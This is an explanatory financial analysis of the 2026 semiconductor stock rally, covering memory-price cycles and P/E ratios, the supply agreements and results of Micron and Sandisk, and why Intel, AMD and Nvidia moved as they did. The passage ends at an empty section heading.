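At the end of June, Micron traded at about eight times expected earnings, compared with about 26 times for the chip index. *Chip Stocks' Best Quarter Ever Is Ending With Some Wild Swings* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives, reported that some professionals took the low ratio as a warning that revenue and profit had peaked.

That sounds backwards because a low P/E normally means a cheap stock, but the ratio depends on earnings, which can swing widely at a memory company. Suppose one earns $2 a share in a bad year, then $8, then $20 in a boom, then $10 as the boom fades, for an average of $10. Investors who value the company on its average earnings pay $120 a share throughout, or 12 times that average.

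| Year | Earnings per share | Share price | P/E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bust | $2 | $120 | 60 |
| Recovery | $8 | $120 | 15 |
| Boom | $20 | $120 | 6 |
| Boom fades | $10 | $120 | 12 |

The stock looks cheapest in the year when earnings are about to halve. If excited buyers push it to $160 in the boom year, it still costs only 8 times earnings. When it returns to $120 a year later, those buyers have lost a quarter of their money, even though the P/E has risen to 12. A forward P/E, which uses next year's earnings, avoids this problem only if analysts predict the fall.

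Micron's earnings rose from $0.70 a share in fiscal 2024, after the glut of 2023, to $7.59 in fiscal 2025, according to its *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025). At the same share price, the P/E would be about eleven times as high on the 2024 earnings as on the 2025 earnings. Investors learned to allow for such swings. Bank of America put Micron's historical range at 8 to 10 times earnings, and Lichtenberg writes that memory stocks have usually traded at single-digit multiples in their best years.

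In June, the market valued Micron at eight times earnings, much as it had valued memory companies in earlier booms. The risk came from the earnings rather than the multiple, because Micron had never earned close to that much before and the shares would be expensive if those earnings didn't last.

The table below estimates the effect of lower chip prices, starting from Micron's unadjusted accounts for the quarter to 28 May and keeping shipments and costs the same. Micron's best quarterly gross margin in any earlier cycle was in the low 60s percent, which the last row roughly matches.

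| Gross margin | Chip prices | Earnings per share, annual rate | P/E at $1,048.51 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | Unchanged | $99 | 11 |
| 70% | 49% lower | $39 | 27 |
| 62% | 59% lower | $26 | 41 |

The last row describes an excellent year by Micron's past standards. But an investor who had paid $1,048.51 a share would still own the stock at about 41 times earnings. A 59 percent fall in memory prices is plausible, since it would only reverse the increases of the first half of 2026.

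### The case that contracts have changed the cycle

Many analysts replied that this cycle differs from earlier ones because AI demand is larger and customers have made multiyear commitments. The best evidence of those commitments is Micron's strategic customer agreements, its version of long-term agreements.

Micron had signed one multi-year supply agreement in March and 16 by 24 June, according to the call transcript in its *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). Most run for five years, to the end of 2030, and those with carmakers run for about three. Customers must buy fixed volumes or pay for them anyway, and these volumes come to roughly 20 percent of Micron's DRAM and a third of its NAND over the period. The largest agreements generally cap the price of existing products at the market level of the second quarter of 2026 and also set a minimum price. Within those limits, the price still resets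 each quarter, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026).

Micron said the floor prices would keep its gross margin on these sales well above the peak of any past cycle. Brian Chin, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, concluded that the historical ceiling "is now a floor". Bank of America argued that Micron's shares therefore deserved to trade at 12 to 15 times earnings instead of 8 to 10.

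According to *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026), customers also committed $22 billion, made up of about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. Micron will return the deposits over time, mostly in the later years of the agreements, but a customer that abandons its agreement loses its deposit, according to Lichtenberg. This makes the agreements much stronger than the loose memoranda that phone makers signed in 2025.

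The agreements guarantee only a small share of Micron's revenue. Fourteen of them guarantee a minimum of about $100 billion in total over four and a half years, or about $22 billion a year. Micron was forecasting $50 billion for the next quarter, a rate of $200 billion a year, so in June the guaranteed minimum was about 11 percent of revenue at the current rate. Micron calls the minimum conservative, expects to sell well above it, and plans to bring half or more of its revenue under such agreements.

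Earnings could also fall sharply even if margins stay high. In the table above, a 70 percent margin is higher than in any earlier cycle, but it still leaves earnings 60 percent below their June level. At Bank of America's higher multiple of 15, the share price would then be about $590.

Fixed and capped prices also limit how much more Micron can earn from the customers who have them, whatever happens to the shortage. Once it has signed all the planned agreements, Micron expects about 40 percent of its revenue to have fixed prices, or caps at or near the level of spring 2026. Moore wrote that Micron's disclosures had led some investors to think the company was capping its prices.

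Vivek Arya, Bank of America's chip analyst, recommended the shares but raised another problem, which he called a memory tax. Memory had grown to about 35 percent of capital spending on AI infrastructure. If that share rises much further, cloud companies get fewer servers for the same budget, and makers of phones and cars buy less memory. High prices can therefore reduce demand even if no new factories open.

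The contracts can't explain much of the spring rally, because investors didn't learn of the deposits, the floors and the $100 billion until June. On 8 May they knew that Micron had signed one five-year agreement and was negotiating others.

### The results of June and September

Micron's next two reports showed that its earnings had not peaked in May. The June figures come from Micron (2026) and the estimates in Lichtenberg. The later figures come from *Micron forecasts quarterly revenue, profit above estimates on AI memory demand* (2026), a Reuters report carried by KSL.

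| Quarter | Revenue | Analysts expected | Adjusted earnings per share | Analysts expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March to May | $41.46 billion | $35.9 billion | $25.11 | $20.86 |
| June to August | $54.23 billion | $51.07 billion | $33.42 | $31.61 |
| September to November (Micron's forecast) | $61.5 billion | $57.02 billion | $38.15 | $35.40 |

Micron's gross margin reached 84.9 percent in the first of these quarters and 87 percent in the second, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Investors who sold in May because they thought profits had peaked were at least two quarters too early.

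Micron also received most of its profit as cash. In the quarter to 28 May, cash from operations was $25.4 billion, or 90 percent of net income. Customers owed Micron $31.0 billion, up from $17.3 billion a quarter earlier. Although such a jump can be a sign that a company is booking sales too eagerly, this one was roughly in line with revenue. The amount owed was equal to about 68 days of sales, against 66 a quarter earlier.

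Micron showed signs of slowing. Its earnings beat estimates by 20 percent in June and by 6 percent in September. Murphy said in June that the outlook reflected "a meaningful moderation in the rate of price increases". Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from 74 percent to 31 percent, and the new forecast implied a further drop to 13 percent.

Part of that last drop occurred because fiscal 2026 had 53 weeks, with the extra week in the final quarter. Revenue per week grew by about 21 percent in that quarter, and the forecast implied growth of about 22 percent in the next. Growth had therefore slowed a lot after May but was no longer slowing by September.

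Micron's share price reacted less and less to its results, rising just over 1 percent in late trading after the September report. Reuters wrote at the time that the stock had more than tripled in 2026, whereas at the end of June it had quadrupled. If that wording is exact, the shares fell over the summer while quarterly earnings rose by a third, so investors were paying a lower multiple of earnings than in June. Investors seem to have accepted the profits but doubted how long they would last.

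Both reports are good evidence that demand was strong. They provide almost no evidence about whether customers would honour the contracts in a glut, because prices were still rising in both quarters and the price floors had yet to matter.

Micron's supply forecast became more favourable to its shareholders over the summer. In June it expected supply to improve gradually in 2028, but by the September report it expected the shortage to worsen in both 2027 and 2028. StockStory's *Micron (NASDAQ:MU) Delivers Strong Q3 Numbers But Inventory Levels Increase* (2026) noted rising inventories in the same results, a mildly unfavourable sign.

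Micron was also expanding capacity, as memory makers do in booms. It planned about $27 billion of capital spending in fiscal 2026, and its guidance implied more than $40 billion in fiscal 2027. Its first new factory in Idaho should start producing wafers in mid-2027 and the second in late 2028. Most of the five-year customer agreements run to the end of 2030, so the new factories will add supply while those agreements are still in force.

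## Sandisk

Sandisk's shares gained even more than Micron's in 2026, although Sandisk is a much smaller company and makes only NAND. Moadel (2026), in *SanDisk Slides 4% Ahead of 8-for-1 Stock Split*, gives a price of $763.41 on 18 November and a gain of 222 percent for the year, so the shares started 2026 at about $237. Reports in late May put the gain at 570 percent, or about $1,590 a share. That figure includes more than two weeks of trading after Burry's post, so it isn't directly comparable with the chip index's 65 percent. (All share prices here are from before 19 November, when Sandisk split each share into eight.)

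### A company that makes only storage

Sandisk was part of the hard-drive maker Western Digital until 21 February 2025, when it became a separate listed company. In the quarter to 28 March 2025, it made an adjusted loss of 30 cents a share and wrote off $1.83 billion of goodwill, the amount a buyer has paid for a business above the value of its identifiable assets.

Sandisk makes its chips with the Japanese company Kioxia, through joint ventures called Flash Ventures. It lends money to the ventures, and little of the factory equipment appears in its own accounts. On 3 April 2026 it owned plant and equipment worth $649 million, and it had spent $134 million on such assets in the previous nine months. Micron, by comparison, was planning to spend about $27 billion in its fiscal year.

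When NAND prices rose, Sandisk could therefore keep most of the extra cash. It repaid $1.9 billion of debt in those nine months and then started buying back shares. But it can't easily expand production without its partner, Kioxia, and it lists this reliance among the risks to its business.

### Why AI data centres buy solid-state drives

A solid-state drive holds far more data per dollar than DRAM and delivers it much faster than a hard drive. Speed matters because AI processors cost their owners money even while they wait for data. During training, data centres use these drives to feed text and images to the processors. They also save copies of the partly trained model so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. When people use the finished model, the drives can store intermediate results from long conversations so the processors don't have to calculate them again.

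Cloud companies test drives for months before they buy in volume. In November 2025, two of the largest were testing Sandisk's products, and Sandisk expected a third to start in 2026 (Sandisk, 2025). Data centres took 12 percent of the storage capacity Sandisk shipped in the quarter to June 2025 and 38 percent a year later, according to Rivkin's *Sandisk (NASDAQ:SNDK)*.

### The results of January and April

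On 29 January, Sandisk (2026) reported adjusted earnings of $6.20 a share, when analysts had expected $3.49, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sandisk, Western Digital beat expectations* (2026). Sandisk expected to earn $12 to $14 a share in the next quarter, and the average analyst forecast had been $5.07, according to the data provider Earnings Whispers. The shares were up 22 percent the next morning, as Zacks' *Sandisk Q2 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Increase Y/Y, Shares Rise* (2026) noted, but Richmond (2026), in *Live*, puts the gain for the day at 6.9 percent.

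On 30 April, Sandisk (2026) reported earnings of $23.41 a share for the quarter to 3 April, more than it had forecast. It forecast $30 to $33 a share for the following quarter, about 30 percent more than analysts expected, according to Doolpa's *SanDisk Q3 FY26* (2026).

| Quarter to | Revenue | Sales to data centres | Adjusted gross margin | Adjusted earnings per share | Analysts expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
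| 3 October 2025 | $2.31 billion | $0.27 billion | 29.9% | $1.22 | $0.89 |
| 2 January 2026 | $3.03 billion | $0.44 billion | 51.1% | $6.20 | $3.49 |
| 3 April 2026 | $5.95 billion | $1.47 billion | 78.4% | $23.41 | $14.66 |
| 3 July 2026 | $8.97 billion | $2.98 billion | 84.6% | $39.25 | $33.28 |
| 2 October 2026 | $11.03 billion | $4.80 billion | 85.1% | $49.51 | $46.27 |

The last row comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *SanDisk Q1 2027* (2026), except for the gross margin, which comes from the Korean report by 박 (2026), *샌디스크, 1Q 매출 378% 급증…데이터센터가 성장 견인*. Three of the analysts' estimates come from Richmond, who for two of them gives only the percentage by which Sandisk beat the estimate.

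In the April quarter, Sandisk's revenue was 3.5 times what it had been a year earlier, while the total cost of making its chips fell slightly, from $1.31 billion to $1.29 billion. The amount of storage it shipped fell by a percentage in the high teens from the previous quarter, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Sandisk Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, while revenue rose 97 percent. Revenue per gigabyte was therefore about 2.4 times as high as in the previous quarter.

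NAND contract prices rose by only about 60 percent over roughly the same months. Sandisk attributed its revenue growth to both higher prices and a shift toward "higher-value customers". Revenue grew faster than prices, which suggests that the shift mattered a lot.

But data centres contributed less to the growth than the category Sandisk calls "edge", which includes chips and drives for PCs and phones. Edge sales rose by $2.0 billion from the previous quarter, while sales to data centres rose by $1.0 billion. AI demand probably still caused much of the edge increase indirectly, because it left PC and phone makers competing for the remaining chips.

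Sandisk's inventories grew while customers were short of NAND, rising 14 percent in the April quarter and another 21 percent by 3 July. This fits TrendForce's January report that NAND makers were controlling shipments to protect profits. Sandisk may also have been building up stock for large data centre orders, which would be harmless.

### How far profits explain the gain

Sandisk and Micron look surprisingly similar over the first half of 2026. The table compares the last quarter of 2025 with the quarter six months later. Micron's quarters end about five weeks before Sandisk's.

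| | Sandisk | Micron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $3.03 billion to $8.97 billion | $13.64 billion to $41.46 billion |
| Gross margin | 51% to 85% | 56% to 85% |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $6.20 to $39.25 | $4.78 to $25.11 |
| Growth in earnings per share | 6.3 times | 5.3 times |

Both companies roughly tripled their revenue and ended with the same margin. Sandisk's earnings grew only a little faster, which doesn't seem enough to explain why its shares did so much better.

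Sandisk's starting point explains more. At the end of 2025, the latest earnings investors had seen from Sandisk were $1.22 a share, from a quarter in which the company kept only 30 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of its chips. Sandisk had not yet reported its $6.20, while Micron had already published its $4.78. If chip prices double and costs stay the same, gross profit rises by about 330 percent from a 30 percent margin, compared with about 180 percent from Micron's 56 percent. More of Sandisk's improvement was therefore still to be reported in 2026, and analysts badly underestimated it. In January they expected $5.07 a share for the quarter in which Sandisk earned $23.41.

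The $237 share price was low only compared with what followed. It was 49 times the latest quarter's annualized earnings, and the shares had already risen nearly fivefold that autumn. Investors clearly expected profits to grow, but they didn't expect Sandisk to earn $70.88 a share in the fiscal year to 3 July. That made $237 about 3.3 times the year's earnings.

Sandisk's reliance on NAND made its shares more sensitive to news about the NAND market. Moadel calls the company's exposure to NAND prices the most direct among memory and storage companies. But this exposure can't explain Sandisk's larger gain by itself, because NAND contract prices rose less than DRAM prices in the first quarter. It mainly means that Sandisk has no other product to rely on if the NAND market weakens.

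The number of shares could also have mattered. Sandisk had 148 million, against about 1.1 billion at Micron, and at the end of 2025 they were worth about $35 billion altogether. An investor who wanted to put in $1 billion had to find sellers for almost 3 percent of the company. At Micron, roughly ten times as valuable, the same order was about 0.3 percent. (The low market value is what matters here. The eight-for-one split gave Sandisk about as many shares as Micron without making it any easier to invest $1 billion.)

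If a shortage of shares or momentum buying had driven the gain, the price should have risen faster than expected profits. The next table therefore shows the share price divided by four times the earnings expected for one quarter. The first forecast is the analysts' average from late January, and the other two are midpoints of Sandisk's guidance.

| Date | Share price | Expected quarterly earnings per share | Price ÷ annualised earnings |
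| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2025 | $237 | $5.07 | 11.7 |
| Late May 2026 | about $1,590 | $31.50 | 12.6 |
| 18 November 2026 | $763 | $56.00 | 3.4 |

Between the end of 2025 and late May, Sandisk's expected earnings grew to 6.2 times their starting level and its share price to 6.7 times. Higher expected profits therefore account for nearly all of the stock's 570 percent gain. This comparison is rougher than a forward P/E, and it doesn't isolate April and May, when Micron's shares rose faster than its earnings forecasts. Some momentum buying may also have kept Sandisk's multiple from falling.

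The shares later rose faster than profits. Richmond gives a high of $2,354.39 for the twelve months to 29 October, nearly ten times the price at the start of 2026. The peak probably came in early summer, since 박 reports buybacks of about 3.2 million shares for $5 billion, an average of only about $1,560 a share, alongside the results for July to September. If the peak came before the August results, the shares rose 48 percent from their late-May level without any new earnings report from Sandisk, to almost 19 times annualised earnings. Momentum buying explains that rise much better than it explains the gains of the first five months of the year.

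### Was the price rise temporary?

Citron argued in February that Sandisk sells a commodity, and Sandisk's later results strengthened part of that case by showing how much of its profit depended on price. Sandisk attributed two thirds of its revenue growth in the quarter ending 3 July to higher prices and one third to volume, but the increase in volume roughly offset the previous quarter's drop. The company was shipping about as much storage as at the end of 2025, for three times the revenue. At half the price, its adjusted operating profit for the quarter would have been 63 percent lower.

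Sandisk argued that its contracts had made its business less cyclical. Its chief executive, David Goeckeler, said in April that a new business model was producing "structurally higher and more durable earnings power". The model uses long-term agreements backed by financial guarantees from customers.

By 30 April, Sandisk had signed five of these agreements, covering more than a third of the storage it expected to ship in the fiscal year starting in July. Three guaranteed at least $42 billion of revenue, backed by more than $11 billion in financial guarantees, according to MarketBeat's *Sandisk Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Investors therefore knew about Sandisk's contracts before Burry's post, whereas Micron didn't disclose comparable terms until June. The contracts were a legitimate reason to pay more for Sandisk's shares that spring.

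On 5 August, Sandisk (2026) announced five more agreements, bringing the total to ten. According to Rivkin, the ten guaranteed at least $93.9 billion at minimum prices, over an average of more than four years. That is up to about $23 billion a year, around half of Sandisk's revenue at its autumn rate and about three times its revenue in fiscal 2025. Micron's guaranteed minimum in June was only about 11 percent of its revenue.

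Richmond puts the guarantees behind these promises at $16.5 billion, only about 18 percent of the minimum revenue. Sandisk had received just $2.5 billion in prepayments and deposits by 3 July. If a glut made NAND much cheaper than the contract minimum, a customer might save more by abandoning its agreement than it would lose in guarantees. Sandisk could sue, but these customers include some of its largest.

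### Record profits and a falling share price

Sandisk's results published in August and on 29 October didn't show a glut. Gross margin rose to 85.1 percent, and sales to data centres reached $4.8 billion, 18 times the figure a year earlier. For the quarter to early January, the company forecast revenue of $12.2 billion to $12.6 billion and earnings of $55 to $57 a share.

Growth was slowing quickly, however. Quarterly revenue grew 97 percent in April's report, 51 percent in August's and 23 percent in October's, and the new forecast implied about 12 percent. Growth also depended increasingly on data centres, which supplied almost 90 percent of the increase in revenue in the quarter reported in October, when edge sales rose just 7 percent and consumer sales fell 29 percent. Analysts' earnings forecasts had also moved closer to Sandisk's results, which beat them by 60 percent in April but only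 7 percent in October.

Nix (2026) reported in *Sandisk-Aktie* that the shares had lost 21 percent in the month before the October results and fell again afterwards. They went from $1,330.61 on the afternoon of 29 October to $845.32 on 5 November, with the second price taken from 24/7 Wall St.'s *SanDisk (SNDK) Drops 12.2%, Erasing About $15 Billion in One Session* (2026). On 17 November the Chinese broker GF Securities cut its forecast for NAND prices and warned of a glut. Moadel blames the warning for that week's selling, but most of the fall had come before it.

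The shares traded at $763.41 on 18 November, two thirds below their peak and 3.4 times annualised earnings. Investors seem to have accepted the argument that the boom was temporary while profits were still setting records. The company's market value was about $109 billion, not much more than the minimum its customers had promised to pay.

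## Intel, AMD and Nvidia

Memory companies alone could not have raised the chip index by 66 percent. Sandisk was not in it, and Micron probably made up about 8 percent of it at the end of March. The index rose by more than 50 percent between then and 8 May, but Micron would have added only about 8 percentage points even if its shares had doubled. Most of the gain came from companies that don't sell memory, some of which were paying more for it.

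### Which companies moved the index

The gains were uneven, according to CNBC's figures for 8 May, quoted in Slashdot's *'Changing of the Guard'?* (2026) and Pension Pulse's *Let The Chips Fall Where They May?* (2026).

| | Week to 8 May | Year to 8 May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | about 25% | well over 200% |
| AMD | about 25% | more than 100% |
| Micron | more than 37% | more than 100% |
| Nvidia | 8% | 15% |
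| Chip index | more than 10% | 66% |

A company's contribution to the index, in percentage points, is its weight at the start of the period multiplied by its gain. The next table gives these contributions for the whole second quarter, using gains reported by Axios. The weights are the limits that probably applied to these companies at the rebalancing on 23 March, so the results are approximate.

| | Starting weight | Gain, April to June | Points added |
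| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | 4% | 216% | 8.7 |
| AMD | 4% | 186% | 7.4 |
| Micron | 8% | more than 100% | more than 8 |
| Broadcom | 10% | 22% | 2.2 |
| Nvidia | 12% | 15% | 1.8 |
| Chip index | 100% | 88% | 88 |

Intel and AMD together made up 8 percent of the index at the start and contributed about 16 points of its 88-point gain. Nvidia and Broadcom, the big winners of the earlier AI boom, made up 22 percent but contributed 4 points.

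The other 25 companies account for up to 60 points. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, which make chip factory equipment, each more than doubled. If each started at the 4 percent limit, together they added more than 12 points. Memory makers buy such equipment, so part of that gain comes from the memory shortage.

The caps also made the index rise faster than the total value of its members. Nvidia was worth $5.4 trillion on 20 May, according to Axios' *Nvidia is no longer the cool kid of chip stocks* (2026). Its 15 percent gain by 8 May had added nearly $700 billion to its value. Intel's gain of well over 200 percent had added more than $370 billion, but it counted for far more in the index.

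### Why AI agents need CPUs

A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and programs. Each of its cores can work quickly through a different list of instructions. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simpler units that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Running an AI model takes a huge number of multiplications, most of which don't depend on each other, so a GPU runs the model much faster than a CPU.

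An AI agent alternates between GPU and CPU work. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug. The model, running on a GPU, writes a command to search the code, which a CPU runs. The model reads the result and changes a few lines, and then a CPU runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent repeats the process. A chatbot that answers from memory needs far less CPU work.

In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) measured how five kinds of agent spent their time on two machines. Searching a large collection of documents took more than 80 percent of one agent's time. For a coding agent, running commands and code took 25 to 38 percent of the time on the machine with the weaker GPU and up to 65 percent on the one with the stronger GPU. But an agent that solved maths problems with an online calculator spent 77 to 88 percent of its time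 running the model. Two of the five researchers work at Intel, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

Other measurements are mostly lower. In *SPORK* (2026), tools took 16 to 37 percent of an agent's time, depending on the task. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that tools took 13 to 24 percent of coding agents' time, but starting up the agent and its software took another 31 to 48 percent.

These shares of time don't translate directly into CPU sales. An agent waiting for a web page barely uses a CPU, which can serve other agents in the meantime. The studies do support the weaker claim that faster GPUs make CPUs matter more. If a task needs 60 seconds of GPU time and 40 of CPU time, doubling the GPU's speed cuts the task to 70 seconds, and the CPU's share rises from 40 to 57 percent.

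CPU sales depend on how many CPUs data centres install for each GPU. Intel's finance chief, Dave Zinsner, said in April that training a model typically takes seven or eight GPUs per CPU and running one takes three or four (Oreskovic, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip Bu Tan crushed Wall Street targets*). He said agents could bring the numbers of GPUs and CPUs level. A data centre with 800 GPUs would then need 800 CPUs instead of about 100, so CPU sales could multiply even if GPU sales stood still.

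AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, described the same shift on the company's May results call. AMD (2026) had estimated in November that the server CPU market would reach about $60 billion by 2030. By May it had raised that estimate to more than $120 billion, and Su attributed most of the increase to agents.

Both companies sell CPUs, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion, and their sales are better evidence. AMD's revenue from server CPUs grew more than 50 percent in the first quarter from a year earlier, and the company expected growth of more than 70 percent in the second. TrendForce, which doesn't sell CPUs, found that a CPU shortage was delaying server assembly that spring.

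Demand for CPUs was a second cause of the rally, separate from the memory shortage. But it came from the same data centres and would probably fade if they stopped expanding. In the PC market, high memory prices hurt the processor makers. Intel and AMD both planned for weaker PC sales in the second half of 2026 because of component costs.

### Intel

A year before the rally, investors were asking whether Intel could survive. The US government then bought about 10 percent of the company, and in September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion. Intel's shares gained 84 percent in 2025 and started 2026 at about $37.

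On 23 April, Intel (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $13.6 billion, up 7 percent from a year earlier. Analysts had expected a 2 percent fall. Data-centre sales rose 22 percent to $5.1 billion. The midpoint of Intel's revenue forecast for the next quarter was $14.3 billion, about 9 percent more than analysts expected. The shares rose 24 percent the next day to $82.57, their biggest one-day gain since 1987, according to Slashdot's *Intel's Stock Soars 24% Friday, Its Biggest One-Day Gain Since 1987* (2026).

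Intel's profits were much weaker than its share price suggested. The company lost $3.7 billion in the quarter, mainly because of $4.1 billion in restructuring and other charges. Without those and some other items, it earned 29 cents a share. Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) disclose that about 6 of the 29 cents came from a one-time gain, and that sales of previously written-down inventory raised the gross margin. Intel expected to earn only 20 cents a share in the next quarter.

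Intel's shares closed at about $108 on 5 May. That was 135 times annualized earnings of $0.80 a share, based on the company's quarterly forecast of $0.20. A proper forward P/E would have been lower because analysts expected profits to grow during the year. At that price, Intel would have needed to earn more than $4 a share, about five times the annualized forecast, to trade at 26 times earnings, roughly the chip index's forward P/E at the end of June.

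Burry wrote on 5 May that he was considering a bet against Intel but found put options on it too expensive, according to Malik (2026), in *INTC Stock Is Up Over 190% YTD*. He wrote that "Intel as the poster child for the top would be poetic", which was a little softer than the headlines that had him calling Intel the "poster child for the top".

His reason was that investors had added "dozens of years of earnings" to chip companies' values within days, because the next year or two looked secure. He wrote that chip companies "will cycle, hard". The claim about dozens of years of earnings was literally true for Intel. Between 23 April and 5 May, its shares rose by about $41, or 52 years of earnings at the rate Intel had just forecast. The figure is so large partly because Intel was earning so little. If its profits recovered to $4 a share, the same $41 would be about ten years of earnings.

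The argument for Intel was that its profits could recover that far. Its product divisions, which design and sell the chips, made an operating profit of $4.1 billion in the quarter. Its factories lost $2.4 billion, partly because the new 18A manufacturing process was still at the expensive early stage. Intel could not meet demand for its server CPUs, was raising prices, and had signed long-term agreements with Google and other customers.

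Intel's stock would not have been cheap even if its factories, the company's biggest problem, had broken even. At $108 a share, Intel was worth about $540 billion, or 33 times the annualised operating profit of its product divisions, before interest and tax. Of the 48 analysts Malik counted, 30 recommended holding the shares and 13 recommended buying them. Their average price target was $79.05, 27 percent below the market price, although analysts are often slow to update targets when a stock moves this fast.

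Intel wants to use its factories to make chips for other companies, but those customers brought in just $174 million in the first quarter. On 5 May, Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs Using Intel, Samsung to Build Device Processors* (2026) described early talks between Apple and Intel that had produced no orders. Intel's shares rose 13 percent that day. On 8 May, Reuters (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the two companies had reached a preliminary deal, and Intel's shares closed 13.9 percent higher, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel shares jump on reported chip production deal with Apple* (2026).

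Intel's gains on those two days compound to 29 percent, more than its gain of about 25 percent for the whole week. Each day added more than $60 billion to Intel's market value, on news of a possible Apple contract with no published price or volume. Such a contract could be worth a lot to Intel because it might persuade other customers to follow. But in the week of Burry's warning, Intel's shares rose mostly on hope about its factories rather than on memory prices or CPU profits.

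Intel's later results partly supported the buyers. AlphaSense's *Intel Corp Earnings* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.5 billion and adjusted earnings of 52 cents a share, against guidance of 38 cents. That was 2.6 times the earnings rate forecast in April, but someone who bought at $108 had still paid 52 times annualized earnings at the new rate.

### AMD

AMD makes both CPUs and GPUs, and was much more profitable than Intel. On 5 May AMD (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $10.3 billion, up 38 percent from a year earlier and above the top of its forecast. Data-centre sales rose 57 percent to $5.8 billion, and adjusted earnings rose 43 percent to $1.37 a share.

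AMD forecast second-quarter revenue of about $11.2 billion, up 46 percent from a year earlier. Its guidance on margins, costs and tax implies adjusted earnings of about $1.59 a share, 16 percent more than in the first quarter.

Those figures are strong but far weaker than Micron's. Su said that most of the growth in server sales had come from selling more chips rather than from higher prices, and that this would continue. AMD's earnings therefore grew only slightly faster than its revenue, while price rises had multiplied Micron's earnings.

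AMD's growth may last longer for the same reason. Customers who bought more CPUs at roughly the old price have less reason to feel overcharged, and AMD's profits don't depend on shortage prices that could halve.

Still, AMD's shares had more than doubled in four months, and near-term profits can't explain that. Buyers were paying for profits they expected in later years. AMD said it expected tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue from AI accelerators in 2027, and earnings of more than $20 a share within its long-term planning period. Meta had agreed to deploy AMD GPUs that will draw up to 6 gigawatts of power, and OpenAI had signed a similar partnership. Deliveries of the new GPUs weren't due to start until the second half of 2026, so in May investors were relying on customers' plans.

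Some of AMD's gain may have come at Broadcom's expense. Broadcom was to supply OpenAI with custom AI chips, but OpenAI reportedly wanted it to finance the first $18 billion phase of production. Broadcom would agree only if Microsoft committed to buying 40 percent of the chips. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *AMD, Micron shares surge on a big day for chip-sector outperformance*, thought the difficulty could bring OpenAI closer to AMD. Moving an order from Broadcom to AMD would not benefit chip companies as a group.

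### Why Nvidia rose so much less

Nvidia's business was growing faster than AMD's or Intel's. Nvidia (2026) reported record revenue of $81.6 billion for the quarter to 26 April, up 85 percent from a year earlier and 20 percent from the previous quarter. Revenue grew more in that quarter than the share price did between New Year and 8 May. Investors were paying less than at New Year for each dollar of Nvidia's sales, and much more for each dollar of Intel's.

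This is largely because investors had expected such growth from Nvidia for years. Its shares rose about 800 percent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, according to Axios. Share prices move on surprises, and in April Intel's return to growth was a bigger surprise than another record at Nvidia. Nvidia's gross margin was also already 75 percent, which left little room for the kind of jump that multiplied profits at Micron and Sandisk.

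Investors were also moving money from Nvidia into other chip stocks. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Nvidia's stock was up only 5.6 percent for the year, although analysts kept raising their earnings forecasts and the company still had about 97 percent of the market for server GPUs.

This pattern only partly fits Burry's description of the market. Indiscriminate buying of anything connected with AI would have lifted Nvidia too. But momentum buyers favour the stocks that have risen fastest, which by May were Micron, Intel and AMD. Investors who sold Nvidia to buy Intel exchanged a company with a 75 percent gross margin for one with a 41 percent margin.

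### Would demand for Nvidia's chips last?

Burry was also betting against Nvidia and made a separate argument about it. In *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III*, published two days after the company's May results, Burry (2026) accepted that demand was strong but wrote that it came from a few buyers whose own needs were distorted by "a training and benchmarking phase that will not last". He compared the effect on Nvidia's suppliers and on data-centre financing to a bullwhip, in which a small movement at one end becomes a large one at the other.

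If a cloud company owns 100 GPUs, buys 50 more this year and needs only 25 more next year, it will be using 17 percent more GPUs next year even though its orders have halved. If a handful of companies make most of the purchases and all slow their buying at the same time, Nvidia's sales could fall sharply while people use AI more than ever.

Nvidia's executives, by contrast, said demand was accelerating among large cloud companies, specialised AI clouds, governments and ordinary businesses, according to MarketBeat (2026). Finance chief Colette Kress pointed to growth in inference, which means running finished models. If customers mostly do that, demand should outlast any race to train new models. Sales may still be concentrated, though, because one type of customer may buy far more than the rest. Four cloud companies alone planned to spend about $700 billion in 2026.

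The shift towards CPUs is ambiguous evidence for Nvidia's case. Running models takes more CPUs per GPU than training them, so the shift may reflect greater use of models. But Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, listed reinforcement learning among the sources of rising CPU demand. In that form of training, a model attempts tasks, such as writing code, and learns from the results. CPUs run the code, so some of the new demand may come from training, the phase that Burry expected to end.

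GPU rental prices are more informative, because customers can't stockpile computing time as they can memory chips. The hourly rent of a B200, one of Nvidia's recent GPUs, roughly doubled from $2.66 to $5.27. This suggests that customers wanted to use the GPUs immediately, and makes it unlikely that many were idle. The increase doesn't show whether customers were training models or running them. The extra rent goes to the GPUs' owners, so Nvidia benefits only if they order more.

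Nvidia's customers kept ordering. Its *Quarterly Results* (2026) shows revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to 26 July, more than double that of a year earlier, and AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings* gives $116 billion for the following quarter. If Burry meant that demand would fade within months, he was wrong. His point about concentration remains untested, because the largest customers have not yet cut their spending at the same time.

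## The six weeks from the end of March to 8 May

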